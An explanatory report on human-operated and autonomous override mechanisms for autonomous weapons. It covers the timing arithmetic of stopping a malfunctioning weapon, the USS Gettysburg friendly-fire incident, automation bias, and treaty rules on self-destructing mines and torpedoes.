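# Human-operated and autonomous override mechanisms for autonomous weapons

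## What is an override, and what does it mean for a weapon to fail safely?

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person approving each one. It can break down, or it can work as designed and still hit something nobody meant it to hit. An override is any mechanism that takes precedence over the weapon's normal control to stop the weapon or put it in a safer condition. A human-operated override acts only when a person uses it, for example by pressing a cease-fire switch or sending an abort command by radio. An autonomous override triggers itself when a preset condition is met, such as the weapon leaving its assigned area.

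The need for such mechanisms predates the current debate about artificial intelligence. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on these weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Two American examples, the rapid-fire gun Phalanx and the Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system, defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, rockets and shells. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017) read the track record of such systems as evidence that they need safeguards against civilian casualties, premature firing and fratricide (killing one's own side).

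Overrides may soon become more important. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg reporting, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If such systems were used, a person's main remaining power over an individual attack would be to stop it.

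### Who selects the target, and who can stop the attack

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". To engage a target is to use force against it. The definition dates from the directive's first edition in 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 edition drops the word "human" before "operator" but keeps the same meaning, because it defines an operator as a person. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026, giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

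Other governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* describes the 2012 American definition as widely used in the international debate because there is no agreed one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) lists this disagreement as one reason that more than a decade of United Nations talks has missed its main goals.

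Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) distinguishes three types of human control. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then waits for a person's approval before continuing (human in the loop). In supervised operation, the machine continues unless the person watching it intervenes (human on the loop). In fully autonomous operation, nobody can watch the machine and correct it in time (human out of the loop). The distinction between the first two matters for stopping a weapon because, if the operator does nothing, a semi-autonomous weapon holds its fire while a supervised one keeps shooting.

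The Pentagon's categories do not match this exactly. The directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous and requires that their operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Its semi-autonomous category depends on who chose the target, so it includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves on a target that an operator picked before launch. In Horowitz's description of one such missile, the pilot fires at what he believes is an enemy radar. The missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, with no human control after launch. A semi-autonomous weapon may therefore have no override once it is in the air, despite its more reassuring label, while an autonomous ship gun can have one within the operator's reach the whole time.

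Policy can also change a weapon's category without any change to its hardware. The Altius drone, from the American company Anduril, can run an entire mission by itself, but Just Security reports that its operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. By contrast, the V2U, a Russian munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous, can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets with no operator involved.

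### The four parts of an override

An override has four steps. Someone or something must detect that the weapon is misbehaving, and someone or something must decide to stop it. The command must then reach the right part of the weapon, where a device must carry it out, for example by breaking the firing circuit, disarming the fuze or turning the fins. If any step fails, the weapon carries on, so even a working abort button won't stop it if the operator hasn't noticed the fault or the radio link is dead.

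Human-operated and autonomous overrides differ mainly in the second part, where either a person or a preset rule gives the order. Both may use the same sensors to reveal a fault and the same switch to cut the firing circuit. A rule works only for faults that someone can define in advance in terms a sensor can measure, such as position, temperature or elapsed time, whereas a person can act on the sense that something looks wrong. An onboard rule also needs no radio, because its command travels along a few centimetres of wire, which an enemy cannot jam from a distance.

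Many designs combine human-operated and autonomous overrides. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended should either terminate it or get further input from the operator before continuing. In the second case, the weapon detects the problem and halts itself, and a person decides whether it may resume. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the order behind the directive's pending update, defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This definition does not specify whether a human or a machine decides that corrective action is needed.

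Handing the decision to a person is not always safe. Scharre recounts the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, a rare but not serious fault, and the autopilot disconnected and returned control to the pilots. The aircraft was still flying normally. The pilots recognised within eleven seconds that they had lost their speed readings, but then misread what the aircraft was doing and stalled it into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The automation had worked as designed by detecting the fault and disconnecting, but the crew could not manage the situation it left them in.

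### Safe states

A weapon's safe state is the condition an override leaves it in, which designers choose because it does the least harm at that moment. The choice is often easy in other fields, because a lathe or a lift is usually safe once it stops moving. A weapon carries explosive, may be travelling at speed, and is often protecting people from an attacker, so its safe state depends on the type of weapon and on when the override acts.

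An inhibit is an override that acts before firing or release. It keeps the round in the barrel or the missile on the rail, and the crew can usually lift it if it turns out to be mistaken. After release, only an abort can stop the attack while the weapon is on its way. Aborts are harder because the weapon still has to come down somewhere, and many weapons, such as ordinary shells, cannot be aborted at all. Neutralisation comes later and makes a weapon harmless if it has missed, failed to explode or is no longer needed.

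The safe state for a weapon like Phalanx can change quickly. Its operator can switch it to automatic when too many missiles are coming in for a person to handle, and an algorithm then picks out and fires on the threats. In peacetime, with friendly aircraft overhead, the safe state is a locked gun, and an override that locks it can prevent a disaster. The same override may lead to the loss of the ship and its crew when a missile is a few seconds from the hull.

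A loitering munition flies to an area, waits there, and dives on a target when it finds one. It is safe if left on the ground before launch, but once it is airborne it can't safely be switched off, because cutting the motor drops a live warhead on whatever is below. Over open water, a controlled crash may do the least harm, while over a town it may be better for the munition to disarm its fuze and fly on to an empty field. In the last second of the dive, neither may be possible. An operator with a working radio link can choose among these options, but Horowitz also describes a type that searches for tanks with an image classifier and that nobody can recall after launch. The designers of such a weapon have to choose the safe state beforehand and build it in.

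A mine stays put, so the problem of where it comes down never arises. While it guards a position, turning it off opens a gap for the enemy, and the troops behind it would not call that safe. When the fighting has moved on, the same mine endangers whoever next crosses the field, and the safe state becomes an inert one. By then there may be nobody watching and no link over which to send a command. Either something inside the mine makes it harmless or a clearance team has to. (Directive 3000.09 leaves mines outside its scope altogether, although they fire without a human decision.)

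Holding fire has a downside in all three cases, and the Pentagon's definition of failure reflects this. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

An override can therefore fail in two ways. In a missed stop, it does not halt a malfunctioning weapon in time. In a false stop, it halts a weapon that was working correctly. Making an override more sensitive, so that it trips on smaller anomalies, usually reduces missed stops but increases false stops.

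When malfunctions are rare, even an accurate monitor can stop working weapons far more often than faulty ones. Suppose a monitor detects 99 percent of malfunctions and wrongly trips in only 1 percent of normal engagements. If one engagement in a thousand involves a malfunction, then a thousand engagements will produce about one justified stop and ten false ones, so roughly ten of every eleven interventions would halt a working weapon. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a false stop does compared with a missed malfunction.

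### Damage potential

Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the amount of damage it could do, if it failed, before a human operator could correct it. This depends mainly on the inherent hazard of the task in its setting and the time from failure to correction. A self-driving car is less hazardous on a closed track than among pedestrians, and a weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser. For weapons, Scharre adds the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition on board, and how far the weapon can reach.

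Suppose a faulty weapon attacks a new wrong target every five seconds, and its operator needs thirty seconds from the first wrong attack to halt it. The weapon would make six wrong attacks. If it carried only four missiles, it would make four and run out before the operator could halt it, so the override would prevent none of them. An onboard monitor that recognised the fault in one second would limit the total to one.

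A reusable armed drone worries Scharre's readers more than a one-shot munition with the same sensor because the drone can carry more ammunition. He compares the HARM, an American missile that homes on radar signals, and the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches a wide area for radars, with hypothetical drones that would hunt radars and return. A defective Harpy can make only one wrong attack, while a drone with the same defect and several missiles can make several. Scharre also points out that identical weapons share identical flaws, so a military has to consider the combined damage potential of every copy in operation. A hundred single-use munitions with the same software error could make as many wrong attacks as one drone with a hundred missiles.

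All four parts of the override affect the time from failure to correction. In supervised operation, Scharre writes, delay can come from the communications link and from the time a person needs to understand that something is wrong and work out the right response. The operator may also learn of the fault only from its first bad result. Scharre describes the human as a fail-safe because supervision limits the damage but does not necessarily prevent the first mistake. He defines the time to correction in terms of a human's response, but the same reasoning applies to an autonomous override, with the monitor's reaction time in place of the person's. An autonomous override is faster only for faults the monitor can recognise.

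### Malfunctions and wrong targets

The word "failure" covers more than those faults. Directive 3000.09 lists software errors and broken components among the causes of failure, but also decoys, jamming, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The directive is meant to prevent an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. This can happen even when the weapon is working properly.

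Scharre describes a malfunction in eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computers shut down when the jets crossed the international date line, because testing had never exposed the software to that crossing. An autonomous override suits a fault like this because a simple circuit can easily detect that a computer has stopped responding, and can do so far faster than a distant operator.

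In Horowitz's example, the missile finds a radar on the roof of a school. The motor is running, the seeker has a valid signal, the missile is where it should be, and every onboard measurement is within range. A person who saw a picture of the roof might stop the attack, but this missile does not send pictures or accept commands.

Engineers also distinguish verification, which in Hall's terms checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it operates as intended. A monitor that checks a weapon against its written requirements misses whatever they leave out. If nobody wrote down that radars may sit on schools, the monitor cannot check for that case.

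A monitor also cannot always rely on the weapon's own confidence scores to reveal errors. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. An override set to trip when confidence falls too low would have missed all of those errors. By contrast, a human operator who would recognise a school at once may not notice that a navigation sensor has begun to drift, because the map on the screen takes its position from that sensor.

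Limits on time and area partly solve this problem because they do not require a person or software to recognise the error. A munition that must stop at the edge of a ten-kilometre box will stop there whether it strayed because of a broken gyroscope or because it was pursuing the wrong convoy. The limit does not protect a school inside the box.

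## When can a human operator stop a malfunctioning weapon in time?

A person can stop a faulty weapon only if the whole override finishes before the harm does. Each of the four parts of an override takes time, so the operator succeeds when:

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to act < time to harm

The time to harm runs from the start of the fault to the last moment when stopping the weapon still helps. That moment can come before impact, because destroying a missile a few metres from an airliner may still bring the airliner down.

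Engineers can make the last two steps on the left very short, for example by wiring a switch to the gun. Noticing and deciding usually take longest, and they depend on people and on what their screens show them. In December 2024 an American cruiser fired two missiles at American fighters within about a minute, and almost five minutes passed before the officer running the watch gave any order to stop.

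### Devices for stopping a weapon

The simplest human-operated override is a spoken order, such as "hold fire" or "cease fire". Another person has to hear the order, believe it and work a control, which adds a second person's reaction time. The order also has to make clear whether it covers missiles already in the air, because the crew lose seconds if they have to ask.

A firing inhibit switch physically breaks the circuit that carries the current to fire a gun or ignite a missile's motor. While the circuit is open, the fire-control computer cannot fire the weapon, even if its software has crashed or is sending firing commands in error. If the switch takes a key, whoever holds the key also decides when the weapon can fire again. Crews need to test the switch because its contacts can fuse together, which keeps the circuit closed even after an operator turns the key.

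Cutting the power, a cruder method, stops the motors that aim the gun and feed it ammunition. This helps when the aiming mechanism has failed, because a firing inhibit would stop the gun from firing but not from swinging its barrel. But a power cut doesn't remove the energy stored in a spinning barrel, a compressed spring or a charged capacitor, so the weapon may keep moving for a while. It may also shut down the radar and the screens, and restarting them takes time that the crew won't have if a real attack follows.

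After launch, the operator needs a way to send commands to the weapon, usually a radio link. Depending on the design, a command can turn the weapon away, disarm it or destroy it in the air. Some missiles also rely on guidance signals from the ship or aircraft that launched them. An operator can switch off those signals so that the missile misses, but its warhead may stay live and the operator can't control where the missile lands. This doesn't work on fire-and-forget missiles, which don't use signals from the launcher.

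Loitering munitions allow the least drastic abort. If the link works and the munition has enough height left, the operator can call off the dive and send it back to circling. A mistaken abort then loses one pass over the target, whereas a mistaken self-destruct command loses the whole weapon. Operators who know this can stop an attack when they merely suspect a problem, which shortens the time they need to decide.

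### How many rounds a reaction costs

Guns leave the operator the least time. If a gun fires 75 rounds a second and its operator needs three seconds from the first wrong round to open the firing circuit, it fires 225 rounds in that time. If the operator takes half as long, it still fires about 112. To limit the error to ten rounds, all four steps together would have to take about 0.13 seconds, which is too little time for the operator to read a display or question what it shows.

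The gun fires more rounds if the operator learns of the fault only from where they land. With a flight time of 1.5 seconds, the three-second reaction begins 1.5 seconds late, so the gun fires for 4.5 seconds in all, or about 337 rounds. About 112 of those are still in the air when the circuit opens, and the operator cannot stop them.

A pause in firing changes the result more than a faster operator does. If the same gun fires for one second and then waits two seconds before the next burst, an operator with a three-second reaction can stop it after 75 rounds. But the pauses also mean the gun puts fewer rounds into the path of a real missile. A designer who wants a human override on a fast gun has to give up some of its rate of fire or accept that the override will protect only against the second and later bursts.

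The three seconds are an assumption. The nearest civilian comparison is automated driving, where a person has to take over from a machine at short notice. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) draws several lessons from the vehicle industry because most of the existing research concerns automation, the older field, and because users may meet very similar problems with automated and autonomous systems.

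Takeover times measured in cars apply only partly to weapons. When a car asks its driver to take over, it has already detected the problem, and the takeover time is measured from the alarm. A gun that has classified a friendly aircraft as a threat may give no alarm, because its software is running normally. A driver can also look out of the windscreen, whereas the operator of a remote weapon, Puscas points out, senses the machine and its surroundings through an interface. Both differences suggest that a weapon's operator would be slower than a driver. But a sailor on watch has trained for the task and is supposed to be looking at the screen, while a driver who trusts the car may be looking at a phone.

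Safety depends on how long the slowest operators take in bad conditions, so an average reaction time is not enough to judge an override. Suppose operators take three seconds on average, but one in ten takes more than eight, perhaps because of fatigue or a second alarm elsewhere. If operators have five seconds to stop the weapon, the override fails at least one time in ten, even though the average reaction time is within the limit.

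### The time available after launch

Missiles give the operator more time, but less than their full flight time. For example, a missile might take 40 seconds to reach its target. If the abort command takes one second to arrive, the missile takes another second to respond, and the operator has to destroy it at least three seconds before impact to spare anyone at the target, the operator has 35 seconds to notice the error and decide.

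A loitering munition may circle for an hour and then dive for eight seconds. With the same delays and safety margin, its operator has three seconds. If the munition picks the wrong target at the end of the hour, the operator has no error to notice before then. A designer could make the munition display its chosen target and keep circling for ten seconds before it dives. The operator would then have 13 seconds, but a moving target would also have ten more seconds to get away.

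These figures assume that the operator is watching. Suppose one person supervises ten munitions and checks each video feed in turn for three seconds. A full round takes 30 seconds, so an error that begins just after the operator looks away can go unseen for 27 seconds, which is longer than the 13 seconds provided by the dive and the ten-second pause together. Adding a second operator and giving each person five feeds cuts the longest wait to 12 seconds, which leaves about one second to decide. An alert that directs the operator to the right screen as soon as a munition chooses a target would help more, because it removes the wait.

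### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 surface-to-air missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser was responsible for the air defence of the carrier and its escorts. The first missile destroyed its target, and both crew members ejected and survived. The second missed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the error to a lack of joint training, cohesion in the strike group and "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that crew members speak up firmly when they think something is going wrong.

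The captain decided to fire, and the ship did not select its targets automatically, so the case is not evidence of how often automatic targeting goes wrong. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The case is still relevant here because the people around the captain had to recognise that an attack already under way was a mistake and stop it, which is much the same task that someone supervising an autonomous weapon faces.

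The fighters appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown" contacts, and the team in the combat information centre mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists what had gone wrong by then. The watch was changing over, and a helicopter was landing, which reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar. The radar on an airborne early-warning plane had a fault, and so did the cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which signals an aircraft and recognises a friendly one by its coded reply.

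Faulty equipment is less dangerous when its users know about the fault. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know the IFF system wasn't working, so they could not distinguish a friendly jet's missing reply from an enemy missile's silence. Observers on the cruiser also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, so hostile missiles seemed the obvious explanation for anything still in the air.

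Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the sequence of the shooting from the Navy's investigation. The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a contact that the watch had earlier labelled a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. TWZ adds that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard.

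Somebody noticed the error within about a minute of the first launch, but the decision to stop took too long. A stop order had to reach the firing crew within roughly that same minute to prevent the second launch, and it came several minutes too late. A faster switch or a better radio link to the missile would have made little difference, because nobody with the authority to use one had decided to.

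The people who noticed first also had information that did not come from the cruiser's faulty picture. The lawyer was looking at friendly symbols, and the fighter crews could see the missile through their canopy. None of them had a control that could stop it. The crew of the first jet watched the missile climb, change course and turn towards them, and they could only eject. A supervisor of autonomous weapons could have a stop button but no independent view of the target.

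Investigators of the shooting concluded that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to a passage quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with a one-minute window unless most of that time came before the first launch, while the returning jets were misidentified. An order to hold fire then would have been an inhibit. After launch, the crew needed an abort and had far less time to order it.

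The investigation also found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose that subordinate commanders have some freedom to act, and that their superiors must override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. This is supervised operation with a person in place of the machine, since the subordinate proceeds unless the supervisor objects. It failed here even though the supervisor and subordinate spoke the same language and served in the same navy.

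The cruiser also targeted a third friendly jet that night but did not fire. The public accounts don't include the reason. Somebody may have recognised the mistake, or the firing may have stopped for another reason. A shot that the crew held back would be more useful evidence about human overrides than the two that they fired.

### Whether the crew stopped the second missile

The second missile may have missed because someone on the cruiser recognised the mistake and cut the missile's guidance in time. Fox News (2024) reported the near miss before the Pentagon disclosed it, but its source said only that the cruiser had almost shot down two friendly jets.

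The second jet's crew told investigators that they saw the first jet hit, then a missile turning towards their own aircraft. The pilot lit the afterburners to outrun it and told his weapon systems officer to wait one more second before ejecting. They saw its motor burn out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, close enough to shake the aircraft, before exploding in the water. The Aviationist gives the distance as 100 feet.

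That account suggests a missile that ran short of energy while chasing an accelerating target. It doesn't rule out a late guidance cut, since the crew could not have seen one. The explosion doesn't settle the matter either, because switching off the guidance need not disarm the warhead. The lack of a stop order is stronger evidence against a cut. If the battle watch captain ordered nothing for almost five minutes, anyone on the cruiser who cut the guidance did so without his order, and the published findings don't mention a sailor doing this. The Navy blacked out much of the report before releasing it, so the point remains unproven. On the present evidence, the second missile counts as a miss and doesn't prove that a crew can call back a missile in time.

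### Kuwait in 2026 and the older cases

A larger accident followed fourteen months later, on 1 March 2026, when three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the American attacks on Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* (2026). In this first statement, issued while an investigation was under way, Central Command did not say what the operators saw, how far apart the three shots came or whether anyone tried to stop them. The interval matters most, because somebody had a chance to save the second and third aircraft if the shots came minutes apart, but probably not if they came seconds apart.

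Bode and Watts (2021) base their argument in *Meaning-less Human Control* mainly on the best-known earlier accidents, four sets of failures in air defence. Three involve airliners: Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser Vincennes shot down in July 1988; Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, lost in July 2014; and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, lost in January 2020. The fourth is a group of incidents in which Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, hit friendly aircraft. They also catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems, a type of weapon that at least 89 militaries use.

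Bode and Watts conclude from this material that human control over air defence has become effectively meaningless in some situations, in two senses. First, operators cannot deliberate over specific decisions, because the systems work too fast, the tasks are too complex and the demands on the operators are too great. Second, as militaries handed more functions to machines over the decades, the operator's part shrank from active control to passive supervision. This leaves operators with what Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex roles", in which they do almost nothing for most of the watch and then have seconds to judge whether the machine is right.

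They also see this arrangement becoming a norm. Armed forces have operated air defences this way for decades with little public discussion, so a small role for the operator has come to seem appropriate. Governments debating autonomous weapons at the United Nations may then accept this practice as adequate human control, even though it has already failed several times.

### Trust in the display

Bode and Watts say an operator needs three things to have real control: an understanding of how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses; an understanding of the situation; and the ability to question the machine's decisions instead of over-trusting it. They add that the operator must be able to abort the attack, but a working abort button does not satisfy any of the three conditions.

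The Gettysburg's crew fell short on all three. They did not know that their IFF equipment was failing. The Aviationist reports from the investigation that watch-team members did not understand when the strike aircraft would leave and return. Breaking Defense notes that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

That last finding describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. Extra time can't prevent this bias from defeating an override. If the display has labelled a friendly jet as a missile, and the operator has no other evidence or disregards it, the operator will approve the shot after thirty seconds as readily as after three. A successful override therefore requires the operator to have enough time and to reach the right decision within it.

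One accident cannot show how much of the Gettysburg's error came from misplaced trust, because the faulty equipment, the change of watch, the incomplete briefing and the fear of a real attack all made the same error more likely. Separating these causes would take an experiment in which comparable crews face the same contacts, some with a correct label on the screen and others with a wrong one.

Too little trust is also dangerous. Puscas lists under-trust and over-trust among the risks of automation, and expects artificial intelligence to worsen both. An operator who has seen many false alarms may start to override correct engagements. On a ship under missile attack, stopping a correct engagement could do more harm than failing to stop a mistaken one.

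### Whether training, staffing and better displays restore control

The Navy treats the Gettysburg failure as one that ordinary remedies can fix. This amounts to a reply to Bode and Watts, although the Navy doesn't mention them. One officer told TWZ that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said that the Navy had put more than $55 million into correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that manages the cruiser's sensors and weapons. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives.

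The cruiser and the carrier had practised little together, which supports this view. The Gettysburg operated with the strike group on seven of the 45 days before the shooting, and an oiler shortage had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser had no part in planning that night's strikes. A crew that had helped plan them would have been more likely to know that friendly jets were still returning, and could have avoided firing on them without reacting any faster. In Scharre's account, control over an autonomous system consists of the ability to predict how it will behave in its operating environment and the ability to correct its failures. Joint planning improves prediction hours before anyone has to stop the weapon.

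Staffing is a harder remedy to deliver. A senior Navy official told Breaking Defense that the service had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea, but insisted that fleet commanders do not certify ships to deploy unless they have the people they need. The official would not claim "full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that could happen.

Better interfaces could help operators notice a malfunction. Puscas describes the interface as the place where an operator monitors a weapon and, if necessary, deactivates or overrides it. She says people must be able to achieve their goals with it and must be trained to use it. The Gettysburg's watch could not have noticed that its IFF was failing through vigilance alone, but a display could have shown them. More information can also slow an operator down, however. One proposal for weapons that use machine learning is to show part of the software's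 reasoning on a dashboard, but Puscas warns that such aids add complexity and can compromise control. The gun that fires 75 rounds a second would keep firing at that rate while its operator read an explanation.

Weapons that keep learning in service also make training harder, because a system can change after an operator has learned when to trust it. Puscas concludes that crews would need additional courses and methods to keep their expectations accurate. A navy that could find only two days for a joint exercise might struggle to provide this extra training.

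Bode and Watts accept that stringent training is necessary, but argue that it is not sufficient. In their view, the complexity of people working with machines limits what an operator can control in a specific decision, and air defence operators are currently, if unintentionally, "set up to fail". They want international law to require the three conditions and prohibit weapons that go beyond them.

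They chose their cases because an aircraft had come down, so the cases show how human control fails but not how often. Air Force Times cites a count of more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces between October 2023 and the night of the shooting. In some of those encounters, a sailor may have doubted an "unknown" label and held fire, but such decisions seldom lead to a long report. Without a count of them, nobody can say whether air defence operators usually or rarely catch the machine's mistakes.

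The claim that control is meaningless is strongest for a weapon that is already firing at high speed. No training or display will let a person complete four steps in 0.13 seconds, so for a fast gun in automatic mode, the human-operated override can limit a long malfunction but not prevent the first burst. The claim is weaker for the decision to let the weapon fire. The Gettysburg's investigators found that the people on watch had enough time and information for that decision. A navy can change most of what stopped them from using it, which included a fault nobody had reported, a plan they had not seen, and colleagues who did not speak up.

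Bode and Watts regard the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of use as the decisive part of human control, more important than limits on the weapon's design or on where it operates. That seems right for weapons that leave the operator half a minute. But for the fast gun, it means relying on the operator at the moment when they can do least. The useful human decisions come earlier: whether to switch on the automatic mode, in which direction, and whose aircraft may still be in the air when it is on.

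## How do timers and self-destruct devices make a weapon fail safely?

A commander can set a timer before releasing a weapon to limit how long it stays dangerous. The timer needs no radio link or human monitoring, and it works the same way whether the weapon has malfunctioned or outlived its purpose. Navies needed such devices long before electronics, because a mine that breaks loose or a torpedo that misses still carries its explosive and can sink any ship it hits.

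Governments agreed on overrides of this kind in 1907 in Hague Convention VIII, a treaty on sea mines (text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian). Under Article 1, drifting mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless when they have missed their target.

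Simple mechanisms can detect all of these conditions. Clockwork can measure an hour. Tension in a mooring cable can hold back a spring that opens the firing circuit when the cable breaks. When a torpedo runs out of fuel and slows down, a valve can let in water and sink it.

The treaty bound fewer navies than this suggests. States whose mines lacked these features only had to convert them "as soon as possible", and the rules applied in a war only if every country fighting had joined. A legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the treaty has not strictly applied in any war since. The treaty's rules on mines cover only those that explode on contact, not modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field or noise. The article still credits the treaty with influencing customary law, the unwritten rules that states create through long practice.

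### Torpedoes that turn back

The Hague rule on torpedoes protects other ships after an attack, but not the ship that fired. If a torpedo's rudder jams to one side, the torpedo runs in a circle and may come back with most of its fuel left. If it travels at 20 metres a second and starts circling as soon as it leaves the tube, on a circle 300 metres across, it returns to its starting point after about 47 seconds. A device that sinks it at the end of a ten-minute run would act far too late to protect the ship that fired it.

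Circular-run protection therefore depends on direction. A gyroscope records the torpedo's launch heading, and a switch stops the motor or disarms the warhead if the torpedo turns too far from that heading. With a limit of 180 degrees, the switch in this example trips after about 24 seconds, when the torpedo is 300 metres from its starting point.

This works only if the fault that makes the torpedo circle does not also affect the switch. If the steering and the switch share one gyroscope, a gyroscope fault can send the torpedo in a circle while the switch still registers a straight course. The limit can also stop a torpedo wrongly, because a homing torpedo that has lost its target may need to turn round and search again. A designer can allow wider turns once the torpedo is well away from the ship, but this makes the device more complicated.

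### Self-destruction and running out of power

Land mines create the same problem in larger numbers, because an army can scatter thousands of them from the air and then move on. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, regulates them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It entered into force in 1998 and has 106 parties, according to United Nations records.

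Under the protocol's definitions, a self-destruction mechanism destroys the munition, in practice by setting off its explosive. A self-neutralisation mechanism leaves the munition intact but makes it inoperable, for example by moving the detonator out of line with the main charge. Self-deactivation also leaves the munition intact, but it happens when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out permanently.

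Self-destruction and self-neutralisation both require a device to act. In a self-destructing mine, the clock has to keep running, the circuit has to deliver its current and the detonator has to fire. If any of these fails, the mine may stay armed. Self-deactivation requires no such action, because a mine that fires electrically can't go off on command without current, and its battery loses charge whether or not anything else in the mine works. Many lorry brakes follow the same principle, with compressed air holding them off so that a leak applies them.

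The two methods also complement each other, because a battery that dies too early to trigger the self-destruct device still disarms the mine.

A battery that runs down is a reliable safeguard only if nothing else can fire the mine. A mechanical fuze that needs no current could still set it off after the battery dies. The battery must also run down on time, and cold weather can delay this by slowing the reactions that drain it. The protocol closes one loophole by prohibiting self-deactivating mines with an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tampers with the mine, if that device can still work after the mine itself has stopped working.

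### How good the backup has to be

The protocol's Technical Annex sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At most 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that at most one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

Suppose the self-destruct device only just meets its limit and fails in one mine in ten. If *b* is the share of those mines in which the backup fails too, then:

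0.10 × *b* ≤ 0.001, so *b* ≤ 0.01

Out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain after day 30, and up to 10 of those may still work after day 120, so the backup may fail in at most one case in a hundred. If the self-destruct device fails in only 1 percent of mines, the backup may fail in up to one case in ten and still meet the day-120 limit.

This one-in-a-hundred limit applies to mines in which the first device has already failed, and those mines may be more likely than average to have a faulty backup. Suppose a manufacturing fault disables both devices in 1 percent of mines. In separate tests on ordinary mines, the self-destruct device meets its 10 percent limit and the backup fails only once in a hundred. But 100 of the 10,000 mines stay live after day 120, ten times as many as the protocol allows.

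Even mines that meet the limits leave work for clearance teams. Dead and live mines look the same from outside, so if 10 of the 1,000 remaining mines are live, a team has to treat all 1,000 as live.

The numbers also do not apply to many mines. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need an effective self-destruct or self-neutralising device, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible". Hand-laid anti-personnel mines need neither the device nor the backup if soldiers instead fence and watch the minefield and clear it before they leave.

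### American mines in tests and in Kuwait

The United States claims far better results than the protocol requires. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a study by the audit agency of the US Congress, cites a Pentagon office's statement that tests of almost 67,000 self-destructing mines over 14 years left no live mines. The Arms Control Association reports a stronger claim by Lincoln Bloomfield, then an assistant secretary of state, that the self-destruct devices had never failed in more than 60,000 tests.

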